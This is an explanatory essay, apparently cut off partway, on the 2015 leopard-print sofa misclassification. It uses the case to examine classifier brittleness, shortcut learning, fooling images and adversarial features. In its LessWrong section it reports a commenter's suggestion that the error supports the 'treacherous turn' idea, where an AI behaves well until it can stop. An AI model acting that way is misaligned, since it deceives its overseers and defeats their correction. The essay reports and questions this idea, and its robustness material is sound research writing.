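# Is the leopard-print sofa error brittleness? Classifiers that do well in training and fail on human categories

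## The leopard-print sofa test and the argument over it

The leopard-print sofa test is an informal image-recognition experiment from May 2015. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, a post on his machine-learning blog, Khurshudov (2015) gave a photograph of a sofa in spotted upholstery to a widely used image classifier, which labelled it a big cat. Headlines at the time were comparing such programs favourably with human beings, and the mistake was soon discussed elsewhere. By September, *Exploring Online Ad Images Using a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Approach* (2015), an academic paper on advertising pictures, had cited it as a flaw to keep in mind. In November it set off an argument on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI, over whether the classifier had gone wrong or had done exactly what its training rewarded.

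### How an image classifier works

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The standard list at the time came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the field's main benchmark. The version used in the 2012 competition has 1,000 classes. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists leopard as class 288, jaguar as 290 and cheetah as 293. No class is called simply "sofa", and the nearest is 831, "studio couch, day bed". There is also no class for "none of these", so the classifier gives every picture 1,000 probabilities that add up to one and reports the class with the highest.

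The builders of ImageNet searched Flickr and other sites for pictures of each class, then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, check that each picture showed that class. This procedure is the labelling rule, which determines which class counts as correct. It produced 1,281,167 training images, about 1,280 per class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Because all three sets come from the same kind of search, a good test score is evidence about how a classifier performs on the training distribution, the population of labelled images that the training examples are supposed to sample. It is much weaker evidence about performance on out-of-distribution images, which are of a kind that is absent from that population or very rare in it. ImageNet cannot contain many leopard-print sofas, though nobody seems to have counted them.

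Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical settings to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For networks of this type, the loss on one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. An untrained network that divides probability evenly among the classes gives each one p = 0.001, for a loss of about 6.9. A training tutorial for Caffe, the Berkeley software that Khurshudov used, lists an expected starting value of around 7. Because the loss depends only on p, a network that puts 60 per cent on the right class has the same loss whether the other 40 per cent goes to a similar class or an absurd one.

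The network in the sofa test was a convolutional network, a design that builds its output up from small local patterns. In a worked example from Caffe, the input is 227 by 227 pixels and the first layer has 96 filters, each a template 11 pixels across. The network slides every filter over the picture and records how well each spot matches. Later layers apply filters to those records, so they respond to increasingly complex combinations of patterns. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the map of responses by keeping the strongest one in each small neighbourhood. The last pooling step leaves a six-by-six grid with 256 filter responses in each cell, and three final layers convert that grid into the 1,000 probabilities.

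### The photograph and class 290

Khurshudov started from a published figure in which a network had correctly labelled a photograph of a leopard, with jaguar and cheetah as distant second and third guesses. This looked impressive because many people cannot tell those animals apart. He then compared their coats. A jaguar has large rosettes with a small dot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain black spots. A network could therefore separate the three cats by their fur alone. To test whether the network was doing this, he needed a picture of the coat pattern on something other than a cat.

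He ran the sofa image through CaffeNet, a free, pretrained network. BAIR, the Berkeley AI research group, describes it as a minor variation on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. The program printed "predicted class: 290". Khurshudov did not look up the number in his account and continued to refer to leopards, but class 290 on the ImageNet list is the jaguar. CaffeNet uses the same numbering as that list. In Caffe's own example, it classifies a photograph of a house cat as 281, tabby.

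To rule out a quirk of CaffeNet, he also tried commercial services, and he presented Clarifai and Wolfram's ImageIdentify as failing too. He then admitted that he had "cheated a bit" by rotating the sofa 90 degrees for ImageIdentify. He thought such a simple change should not alter the output so radically, and he reported that Microsoft's and Google's services also failed on the rotated sofa.

The ImageIdentify failure was at least partly due to the picture's rotation. That June, anglerfish (2015) opened a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears*. It drew over a hundred comments, and some readers repeated the test. Two uploaded the upright picture to ImageIdentify and got "a small sofa" and a settee. Someone writing as one of its developers said that they had not trained it to ignore large rotations, and that showing it couches at all angles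 would fix this fairly easily. Another reader put the picture into a different tool, built on Caffe, and reported "studio couch, day bed" at 97 per cent. These are unverified remarks by forum users, but the Caffe result contradicts the headline result.

The script that Khurshudov printed with his post may explain the contradiction. Its image loader delivers pixel values between 0 and 1, but CaffeNet needs values between 0 and 255, so Caffe's worked example multiplies by 255 before subtracting the average colour. Khurshudov's script subtracts the average without multiplying first. Run exactly as printed, it would give the network a nearly black square with the sofa's contrast cut to a 255th. The script also resizes the photograph to 500 by 500 pixels, so any one 227-pixel crop covers only about a fifth of it and presumably shows a lot of upholstery and not much outline. Perhaps he ran a fuller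 version than he published. Even so, the script reports only the winning class, without its probability, and he did not try the same sofa in plain cloth. The result, class 290, is striking, but it cannot by itself establish that the print determined the output.

CaffeNet often makes mistakes. BVLC, the Berkeley vision laboratory that released it, reports 57.4 per cent accuracy on the validation images, so the network's top answer is wrong for more than four in ten ordinary photographs. Labelling a sofa as a jaguar is a rarer kind of mistake. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, a 2017 paper, sorted the mistakes of publicly available ImageNet networks by which classes they confused. It found two large blocks, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and one of artifacts such as vehicles and devices. Over 98 per cent of the mistakes stayed within a block, so fewer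 than two per cent confused an artifact with a natural object, as the sofa error does.

### Khurshudov's explanation

He offered a two-part explanation and called the first part, which concerns the data, a guess. Leopard-print furniture is so scarce that a classifier loses almost nothing by getting it wrong. He illustrated this with an imaginary set of 99 leopards and one sofa. The spots, meanwhile, are an easy and reliable way to tell the big cats apart. On this account, he wrote, "our algorithm works just like it's supposed to", and adding enough such sofas to the training set would help.

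He then questioned his own answer. He was fairly sure he had never seen such a sofa, yet he did not mistake it for a cat. He thought the network's design explained the difference. A leopard's outline changes with every pose, while its spots are visible in nearly all of them, so a convolutional network can do well by matching spots anywhere in the picture and ignoring how the animal is put together. More images and faster processors would not fix this, in his view, because there will always be another object in an unexpected pattern. He thought recognition required an understanding of parts and their arrangement, and he pointed readers to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's work on an alternative design.

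The argument from design claims more than CaffeNet's design supports. The network's six-by-six grid reaches the final layers with its positions intact, and those layers have a separate weight for every cell, so the design does not prevent the network from learning that spots in the shape of a couch are not a cat. Ordinary training may not push it to learn this, however. One contributor to the anglerfish discussion, who had helped measure human performance on ImageNet, called such networks "very good single glance texture recognizers" and proposed training them on many kinds of object in leopard print so that the texture would no longer reliably indicate the category.

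### The exchange on LessWrong

On 1 November 2015, Sotala (2015), in *[link] New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety* announced an essay criticising several well-known thought experiments about dangerous AI and explaining why he had become less worried. The comments turned to whether neural networks learn "natural" representations of the world. One participant had yet to see a convincing case that they do, and suggested some tests: a natural representation should work on other data sets from the same domain, carry over to new domains, and survive image changes too small to see. Another observed that current algorithms tend to be unreasonably certain about inputs very unlike their training data, and suspected that this was because researchers mostly served commercial settings, where such inputs are rare and mistakes do little harm.

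A commenter brought in Khurshudov's post here, thinking it lent some support to the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. The commenter saw a classifier "seeming to perform well and breaking down in edge cases". The summary that came with the link wrongly said that Google Photos had labelled the sofa a leopard. The post's main result is that CaffeNet labelled it a jaguar, and Khurshudov mentioned Google's services only in passing, without naming Google Photos. The error matters somewhat to the dispute because anyone can look up CaffeNet's training data and loss function, whereas claims about what the training rewarded in a private Google system are guesswork.

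The reply's author wrote, "The classifier isn't breaking down", and argued that the network did what it was trained to do, which was to perform well across the whole training set with little computation for each image. People need about 100 milliseconds for even their fastest recognition, and the author claimed that at that speed they are considerably less accurate than the networks, which take less time and have about a thousandth as many neurons and connections. The author added that people probably make similar mistakes at a glance, and that if they don't make this one, they make more mistakes elsewhere. The author also noted that ImageNet training penalises mistaking a dog for a cat as much as mistaking one breed of dog for another, whereas people treat some errors as far worse than others.

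That describes the loss correctly, since −ln(p) ignores where the misplaced probability goes, but it doesn't adequately explain the sofa error. The loss treats all wrong classes alike for every image in ImageNet, yet *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* reports that nearly all errors confuse one natural thing with another or one artifact with another. Something about this picture, the print or the way Khurshudov fed it to the network, must explain why the network mistook a sofa for an animal.

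One reader in the Sotala thread asked for a study supporting the claim about human speed and denied that speed was much of a defence, since the network was "pretty clearly making mistakes where humans would find the answer obvious". The defender replied that a fair comparison must limit people to a single quick pass of visual processing, which experimenters do by flashing pictures in rapid succession, and cited work comparing networks with monkeys' visual cortex. The defender also conceded that networks make some mistakes that a person would not make even within 150 milliseconds. The other objection in the thread was that a leopard-print sofa is not an edge case at all from a human point of view.

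That remark shows that the two sides meant different things by "edge case". The sofa is surely an edge case if the term means an image that is rare in the training data, but not if it means one that is hard to classify by the standard the labels were meant to capture, since nobody hesitates over it. Elsewhere in the thread, someone discussing a claim from Sotala's essay that was not about sofas had suggested that the statistical problem may not be "identifiable", meaning that the data may fail to single out one solution. For the sofa, this would mean that the training images were compatible both with a network that relies on spots and with one that relies on shape.

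The exchange leaves three views of the error. The first is that the classifier breaks down, because it was supposed to recognise objects and fails on one that any person recognises at once. The second is that the classifier works as trained, but it was trained to achieve low average loss on ImageNet-like photographs with little computation, and that target only partly overlaps with human categories. The third is that training doesn't determine how a classifier will label the sofa, because many different classifiers would have scored equally well on the training and test images and disagreed about the sofa.

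## The view that the classifier is breaking down

People who say that the classifier broke down are complaining that CaffeNet was competent over a narrower range than its respectable ImageNet score suggested, and that nothing in its output marked where the range ended. They don't mean that the software malfunctioned, since it did the arithmetic that its settings specified. Researchers were making the same complaint about AI programs thirty years before the sofa error, and one of their examples also involved spots.

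### Brittle expert systems

In the early 1980s, the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1984) called them "brittle", by which he meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that "they usually don't recognize their own limitations".

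His example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But if the user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but did not represent illness or death.

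MYCIN's one safeguard was to print "unrecognized response" when a user typed a word missing from its vocabulary. This happened with bacteria that were understood only after the program was finished, such as the one behind Legionnaires' disease. MYCIN gave no such warning when every word was in its vocabulary but the situation was outside its competence. CaffeNet lacks even the vocabulary check, because it accepts any grid of pixels of the right size and always names a class.

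Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described brittleness more broadly, as what happens when large software meets problems its builders did not foresee. Their remedy was to spend a decade writing down common-sense knowledge for programs to fall back on. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge. They added that people's competence has an edge too, but the plateau is much broader and the fall is gentler, because people can use more general knowledge when their specific knowledge runs out. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can still look for breaks, or switch it off and on.

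They also imagined a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, give a fuller version from a 1990 book by Lenat and Guha, in which the "patient" is a 1969 Chevrolet. In answer to the program's questions, the user reports that the body has spots, that they are reddish-brown, and that there are no more on the trunk than elsewhere. The program diagnoses measles, although the car is rusty.

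The sofa error closely resembles the Chevrolet error. Spots are good evidence of measles among human patients and of a big cat among animals, but neither program checks whether its input belongs to the right population. One difference counts against the classifier. Entering a Chevrolet into a medical program is misuse, but ImageNet has a class for couches, so CaffeNet was supposed to be able to classify a sofa.

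### Rules that pass the benchmark

The builders of an expert system could in principle work out its limits from its rules. A trained network has no such rules to read, so researchers have to infer from its mistakes what it relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many apparently unrelated mistakes have the same origin, called shortcut learning.

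"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" begins with every possible decision rule for a task and narrows the set down. Most rules don't fit the training images. Some fit them but fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. Of the rules that work on both, a few also keep working when conditions change in ways that people consider irrelevant to the task. These few are the intended solution, and the rest are shortcuts. Shortcuts and the intended solution both pass an ordinary benchmark, because its test images come from the same source as the training images.

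In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, it dropped to random guessing, so it had learned to go by location rather than shape. At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The available shortcuts depend on the network as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using location.

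Geirhos and colleagues cite a higher-stakes example of the same pattern, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. They also cite networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach because they learned to rely on grass, and one that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They argue that larger datasets don't remove the problem, because cows usually do stand on grass and a bigger collection repeats the pattern.

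If CaffeNet relied on the print, the print was a shortcut in this sense, because it separates the big cats on ImageNet but fails on upholstery. Such reliance is plausible, since networks in other experiments classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

Proponents of this argument acknowledge a weakness in it. Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that the star-and-moon network could not possibly have inferred from its training pictures that it was meant to classify by shape. The breakdown must therefore be a failure to do the job people wanted, rather than a failure to learn what was in the training data. It is still reasonable to call this a breakdown, since a bridge built faithfully to a bad drawing can collapse, but the charge then depends on what the job was.

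### Two definitions from 2026

Two recent papers define shortcuts mathematically. They do not agree about the sofa, and the disagreement shows what the breakdown view has to assume.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, complain that the field has no unified formal definition. Theirs applies to tasks with two classes and compares pairs of inputs on which two cues conflict. Take a classifier that has to separate cats from sofas, and let the cues be surface (spotted or plain) and shape. First collect the pairs that differ in surface and match in shape, and compute

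S(surface) = P(the classifier gives both the same class) − P(both truly belong to the same class).

S(shape) is computed in the same way, from pairs that differ in shape and match in surface. Surface is a shortcut relative to shape if S(surface) is smaller than S(shape). The size of the shortcut bias is [S(shape) − S(surface)] / 2, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the classifier uses only spots. A spotted sofa and a plain sofa belong together, but the classifier separates them, so S(surface) = 0 − 1 = −1. A leopard and a spotted sofa belong apart, but the classifier puts them together, so S(shape) = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the maximum. A classifier that used only shape would score 0 on both and have no bias.

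This definition is close to what people mean when they say the classifier broke down. The averages run only over conflicting pairs, so the rarity of leopard-print sofas does not reduce the measured bias. The formula also uses the true labels, which is how Li and colleagues build what they call "erroneous reliance" into the concept, so the definition cannot settle whether the reliance is an error. If the labelling rule sorted things by surface, the same spot-matching classifier would have a bias of zero.

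The definition is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature always matches the true label, any classifier with accuracy strictly between zero and one has at least one shortcut. This follows from their definition of a feature, which is loose enough to include the classifier's own output, provided that it uses both classes. The output then counts as a misleading cue wherever it differs from the true label. So finding that a classifier has a shortcut in this formal sense may show little more than that it makes mistakes. Saying something specific about the sofa requires naming the print as the cue and measuring it.

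*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines shortcut learning as relying on the spurious part of the input, without using the word "error". The paper splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and compares a training population with a deployment population, meaning the cases the program is used on. In training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none.

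By this standard the print may not be spurious. In ordinary web photographs, an animal's coat helps to tell a jaguar from a leopard even when its outline is known, and a rare sofa doesn't change that. The print would become spurious in a furniture shop's catalogue, where the surface adds no information about the class once the shape is known. Anyone who calls the sofa error a shortcut under this definition therefore has to say where the classifier was going to be used. CaffeNet was a free download for anyone to try and came with no such specification.

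The experiment in the same paper doesn't use images, but unlike the sofa test, it has a correct answer that doesn't depend on human categories. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping them in order doesn't change how either algorithm behaves, and it shouldn't change a sound prediction. A model with 59 features had an R² (the share of the variation that its predictions account for, where 1 is perfect) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both. The 59-feature model was therefore better on the original problems but worse after a change that should have made no difference,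 and this can't be defended as a failure only by human standards.

### Fooling images and strange poses

The most direct evidence about silent failure in the sofa network comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used a version of AlexNet that came ready-trained with Caffe. Its error rate of 42.6 per cent is the same as CaffeNet's, so it was very probably the network that Khurshudov ran.

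Researchers used artificial evolution to produce the images. A program changed an image at random, showed the result to the network, and kept it if the network gave any of the 1,000 classes a higher probability than any earlier image had achieved for that class. It repeated this thousands of times. In one version every pixel varied independently, which produces something like television static. After 20,000 rounds the typical class had reached only about 22 per cent, but for 45 classes the program had found static that the network labelled with at least 99 per cent confidence. In the other version the images came from formulas that favour symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds the median confidence was 88 per cent, similar to the figure for natural photographs, and many images exceeded 99.99 per cent although people could not recognise anything in them.

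The network has to give static a label because it has no "none of these" class. That doesn't explain its confidence, because a network could spread its probability evenly across the labels.

The patterned images shared features with the objects they were classified as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned what a whole remote control looks like should become less confident when the buttons keep repeating. A couch covered in rosettes is a similar but less extreme stimulus.

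Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate, which complicates the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues suggest either that the network was harder to fool because it had seen more dogs and cats, or that ImageNet has so many similar breeds that an image which raises the score for one also raises the scores for others, so they split the probability. The second explanation could also apply to a leopard-print sofa, since leopard, jaguar and cheetah would split the probability in the same way. Without the probability, we can't tell whether Khurshudov's "290" was a near-certainty or a narrow win.

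Other researchers kept the object recognisable and changed its presentation. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) tested networks on familiar objects in unusual orientations, using synthetic images so that the experimenters could turn an object to any angle. Two other collections, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, use real photographs. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects at prescribed angles and against prescribed backgrounds, and networks that did well on ImageNet did much worse on these pictures. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that an existing network had misclassified. These images resemble the sofa case more than static does, because a person can usually name the object in them.

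The particular networks discussed so far are now out of date. People now put many questions about pictures to vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked such models to count parts of familiar things that had been altered, such as the legs of an animal with one too many or the stripes of a well-known logo with one added. The models tended to give the usual number instead of the number in the picture.

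The extra-leg error is also a sharp failure after a small departure from the familiar, but it runs in the opposite direction. The identity of the whole animal outweighed a visible detail, whereas in the sofa error a local pattern apparently outweighed the object as a whole. A model that miscounts a dog's legs may still correctly call it a dog, so the result is no reason to expect a current model to see a jaguar in a couch, and it isn't evidence about models released since. Li and colleagues state that scaling up has not solved shortcut learning, but they support this with a 2024 work on language models, so the leopard-print question remains open for recent vision systems.

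### Failures that someone went looking for

Much of this evidence has a selection problem. If a classifier gets 95 per cent of 100,000 photographs right and someone keeps only the mistakes, its accuracy on the remaining 5,000 is zero, regardless of how often it errs overall. ImageNet-A was built in roughly this way. A second network's low score on it is more informative, because it shows that the two networks share weaknesses, but it is still not an error rate for ordinary pictures.

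The fooling images are an even purer case, since the procedure selected them for raising the network's confidence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly describes the strange-poses study as an attack meant to reduce accuracy. The attacker may put the object in any pose and uses the network's internal settings to find one the network misclassifies. Such a search can show that these poses exist, but measuring how common they are requires drawing poses at random. Even then, the result would be a rate over all orientations, including many that photographers rarely capture.

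The objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence. In the pneumonia case, the network's failures were not the reason for choosing the new hospitals. Tanaka and colleagues drew their distortions at random and applied one to every test problem. ObjectNet's photographers followed instructions about angle and background, and no network was used to select the pictures. A score on ObjectNet is therefore a real error rate, although for a deliberately awkward mixture of pictures. These cases support the claim that accuracy can fall a long way when conditions change, without relying on a search for mistakes.

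The selected failures are poor evidence that a classifier usually fails on unusual objects, but good evidence for McCarthy's second charge, that a program gives no sign of having left its domain. McCarthy hand-picked his cholera patient too, and that one case was enough to show that MYCIN could give dangerous advice with no warning. Similarly, a single patch of static labelled with 99 per cent confidence shows that high confidence does not guarantee familiar input. When an adversary supplies the pictures, the existence of such failures is all that matters, because the adversary will search for them.

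The sofa test falls somewhere between a search and a survey. Khurshudov chose the sofa to test a guess about coats, rather than trying random objects until one fooled the network. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a failure found by trial and error, but this one rests on a single sofa, and one reader who repeated the test with another Caffe-based tool got the opposite result.

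## The view that the classifier is optimised for a different target

Defenders of the classifier can accept that it fails on leopard-print sofas and still deny that it malfunctioned. It was trained to minimise average loss, so on this view calling a sofa a jaguar added little to that loss, and a classifier that avoided the mistake might have done worse on more common pictures. To judge the argument, we need to know how much the mistake added to the average loss and how much avoiding it would have raised the loss on other pictures.

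### Average loss and the best possible classifier

The expected risk of a classifier f is its average loss over the whole training distribution, the population that the training images sample:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is an image, y is its correct class and L is the loss. Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the whole population. Training works instead with the empirical risk, which is the average over the N images in the training set:

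R_N(f) = (1/N) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N), y_N)]

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, write the objective for image classifiers in this form and add a regulariser, a term that depends on the network's settings and not on the images. The regulariser typically penalises large settings, so a rule that needs them must lower the loss enough to offset the penalty.

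A kind of image that makes up a share q of the population contributes q times its average loss to the expected risk, so rare kinds carry little weight.

The best classifier need not get rare cases wrong. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible expected error given everything visible in the image, assigns each image the class that is most probable given that image, however rare such images are. If a photograph plainly shows a sofa, and people label such photographs as couches, this classifier labels it "couch" even if only one photograph in a billion looks like that. The definition leaves the label open only when such pictures never occur in the population, because then no label changes the expected error.

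So CaffeNet's answer was not strictly optimal unless the population contains no leopard-print sofas. The defence has to be that it was a good answer for a program with limited resources.

### Ten sofas in 10,000 images

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 990 show leopards, 10 show sofas in leopard print, and 9,000 show things without spots, which we can assume every rule classifies correctly. A rule that uses only spots labels all 1,000 spotted images as leopards, so it misclassifies the 10 sofas, or 0.1 per cent of the total. A rule that uses both spots and shape makes no errors.

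The spots-only rule is therefore optimal only under two conditions. The first is that the program can detect only spots. It should then label every spotted image a leopard, since 99 per cent of them are. The second is that a network of limited size can use shape only by making at least ten extra mistakes elsewhere. If it made fewer than ten, using shape would still reduce the total number of mistakes.

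Training minimises −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label, rather than the number of errors. This creates more pressure to learn about the sofas than an error count suggests. A program that uses only spots can do no better than give every spotted image a probability of 0.99 for leopard and 0.01 for sofa. Each leopard then adds 0.01 to the loss, and each sofa adds 4.6. The ten sofas are one per cent of the spotted images but account for about 82 per cent of the remaining loss. Once a network has learned everything easy, most of the loss it can still reduce comes from rare mistakes.

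If we take the ten sofas out, both rules make no errors and have the same loss, so nothing in the data favours the spots-only rule. It would then be misleading to say that training optimised the classifier for spots, and more accurate to say that it allowed the classifier to use them.

Khurshudov's illustration had 99 leopards and one sofa, so a classifier that always answered "leopard" had an error of one per cent. A crude rule can therefore score well, but any rule that distinguished a sofa from a leopard would have scored 100 per cent. He called the crude rule the simplest, so his argument depends on a preference for simplicity, which minimising the error rate does not by itself produce. The proportions are also wrong for ImageNet, which has roughly as many couches as leopards. A network that called everything a leopard would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. His argument needs an imbalance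 among spotted things, where leopards may well outnumber sofas by far more than 99 to one. He was right that adding spotted sofas would help. If there were 100 of them in the 10,000 images, ignoring shape would add a full percentage point to the error rate.

The commenter on LessWrong defended the classifier on the grounds that its computation is limited. But CaffeNet performs the same operations on every picture, whichever rule it has learned, so using spots alone saves no time. Limited capacity is a better argument. A network with a fixed number of filters may have to give up one distinction to make another, and using shape could then lose more accuracy than it gains. The commenter didn't estimate that loss, and there is some reason to think it was small. CaffeNet had to identify couches in plain fabric somehow, and it can't have used spots for that. It may already have had the evidence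 it needed and given it too little weight.

### How far local patterns go on ImageNet

However, a classifier could identify a couch by a seam, a cushion corner or a wooden foot rather than by its overall shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a program can classify images using only such details.

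Brendel and Bethge altered a standard network, ResNet-50, so that it could not relate distant parts of a picture to each other. The altered network, called a BagNet, calculates how strongly each small square patch of the picture supports each of the 1,000 classes. It then averages these scores over the whole picture and converts the averages into probabilities, so rearranging the patches would not change the answer. In their example, such a network would give a picture of five unconnected wheels a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

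The program's top five answers included the correct class for 80.5 per cent of images when it used patches 17 pixels across, each about 0.6 per cent of the area of the 224-pixel input. AlexNet, which CaffeNet closely copies, does about equally well. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6 per cent. A classifier can therefore reach ImageNet scores like those of 2012 without using information about how an object's parts fit together.

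Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches the program relied on. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It identified book jackets by their text, so it answered "book jacket" for a picture labelled "miniskirt" that had lettering in it. It classified a picture labelled "cleaver" as a Granny Smith apple because of some sliced cucumber. VGG-16, a conventional network, also got the miniskirt and cleaver pictures wrong.

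If a BagNet were shown a leopard-print sofa, patches of fabric would raise the scores for the big cats and patches of cushion edge or leg would raise the score for the couch, so the answer would depend on how much of each was in view. If CaffeNet worked similarly, the close crops in Khurshudov's script would have made the label "jaguar" more likely.

The evidence that conventional networks classify pictures by adding up evidence from separate patches varies with the network. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserves local texture but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, though people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder. They also covered parts of each picture, first one at a time and then together. If a program only adds up patches, the effect of covering several parts equals the sum of the separate effects.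 This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. Brendel and Bethge did not run these comparisons on AlexNet or CaffeNet.

These results partly support the defenders. Local patterns are enough to get most of the available score, so a network that relies on them is doing well at its assigned task. But the more accurate networks combined distant parts more, which suggests that the arrangement of parts helps with the rest. The results don't support the argument from limited computation, because the BagNets, which ignore arrangement, were slower than an ordinary ResNet-50. They processed about 155 images a second against 570, since they shrink the picture less as it passes through the network.

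### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extended the argument from patterns people can see, such as the spots on a sofa, to patterns they cannot. Adversarial examples are images that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but that a network now labels wrongly. Many researchers had regarded them as accidents of overfitting or of the huge number of possible images. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the changes often alter something that does help to predict the label.

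Their definitions concern tasks with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

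A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Standard training takes account only of the first.

Even an ideal classifier would use such features. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose measurements follow bell curves with opposite averages. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate rule gives each one a weight of μ/σ², its average divided by its variance. If one measurement averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages ±0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, their weights are 1 and 400. On a typical positive example they contribute 1 and 4 to a total of 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.02, a change far too small to matter in the first, brings the total to −3 and flips the label, even though the rule is optimal for this population.

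They tested the idea on photographs in two experiments. The first used a network trained to resist adversarial changes. For each training photograph, they chose a second at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it much as it had to the first. They gave the adjusted picture the first photograph's label. A new network, given ordinary training on these pictures, did well on unaltered test images and also resisted adversarial changes considerably. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the fragile patterns are missing from the data.

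The control was another set of pictures, built in the same way but with a network that had no special training. To a person, these pictures mostly resembled the random photographs they had started from, so the labels looked wrong. Training on them still gave good accuracy on the real test images, but almost no resistance.

The second experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
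2. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a different class as the target, say cat.
3. Change the pixels very slightly, until the network labels the photograph "cat".
4. Store the photograph with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on nothing but the result.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

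When the targets were random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 87.9 per cent on a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original data scored 95.3 and 96.6 per cent. In a harder version, the target depended on the true class, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that learned only from what people can see would then call the test dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new networks scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10, and 64.4 per cent on the reduced ImageNet, so the invisible changes must have contained information about the real classes.

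Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a "human-centric phenomenon", since nothing in a network's training favours ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well. The defenders' position on the sofa is a specific case of this argument.

However, the sofa is a poor example of it. By the definitions above, the leopard's coat is probably a robust feature, because nobody can erase its rosettes with changes too small to see. A network trained to resist such changes could make the sofa error just as easily. People also use the coat to recognise leopards. If the network relied on the print, it differs from people in how it classifies something whose coat and shape don't match.

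Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case that resembles the tie between the two rules. Many classifiers in this case are perfectly accurate, and at least one is also perfectly robust, but standard training still produces a fragile one. Accuracy cannot explain this result, since the robust classifier is just as accurate.

### Replies to the experiments

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, along with the research team's replies. Three of the comments directly address what the second experiment proves.

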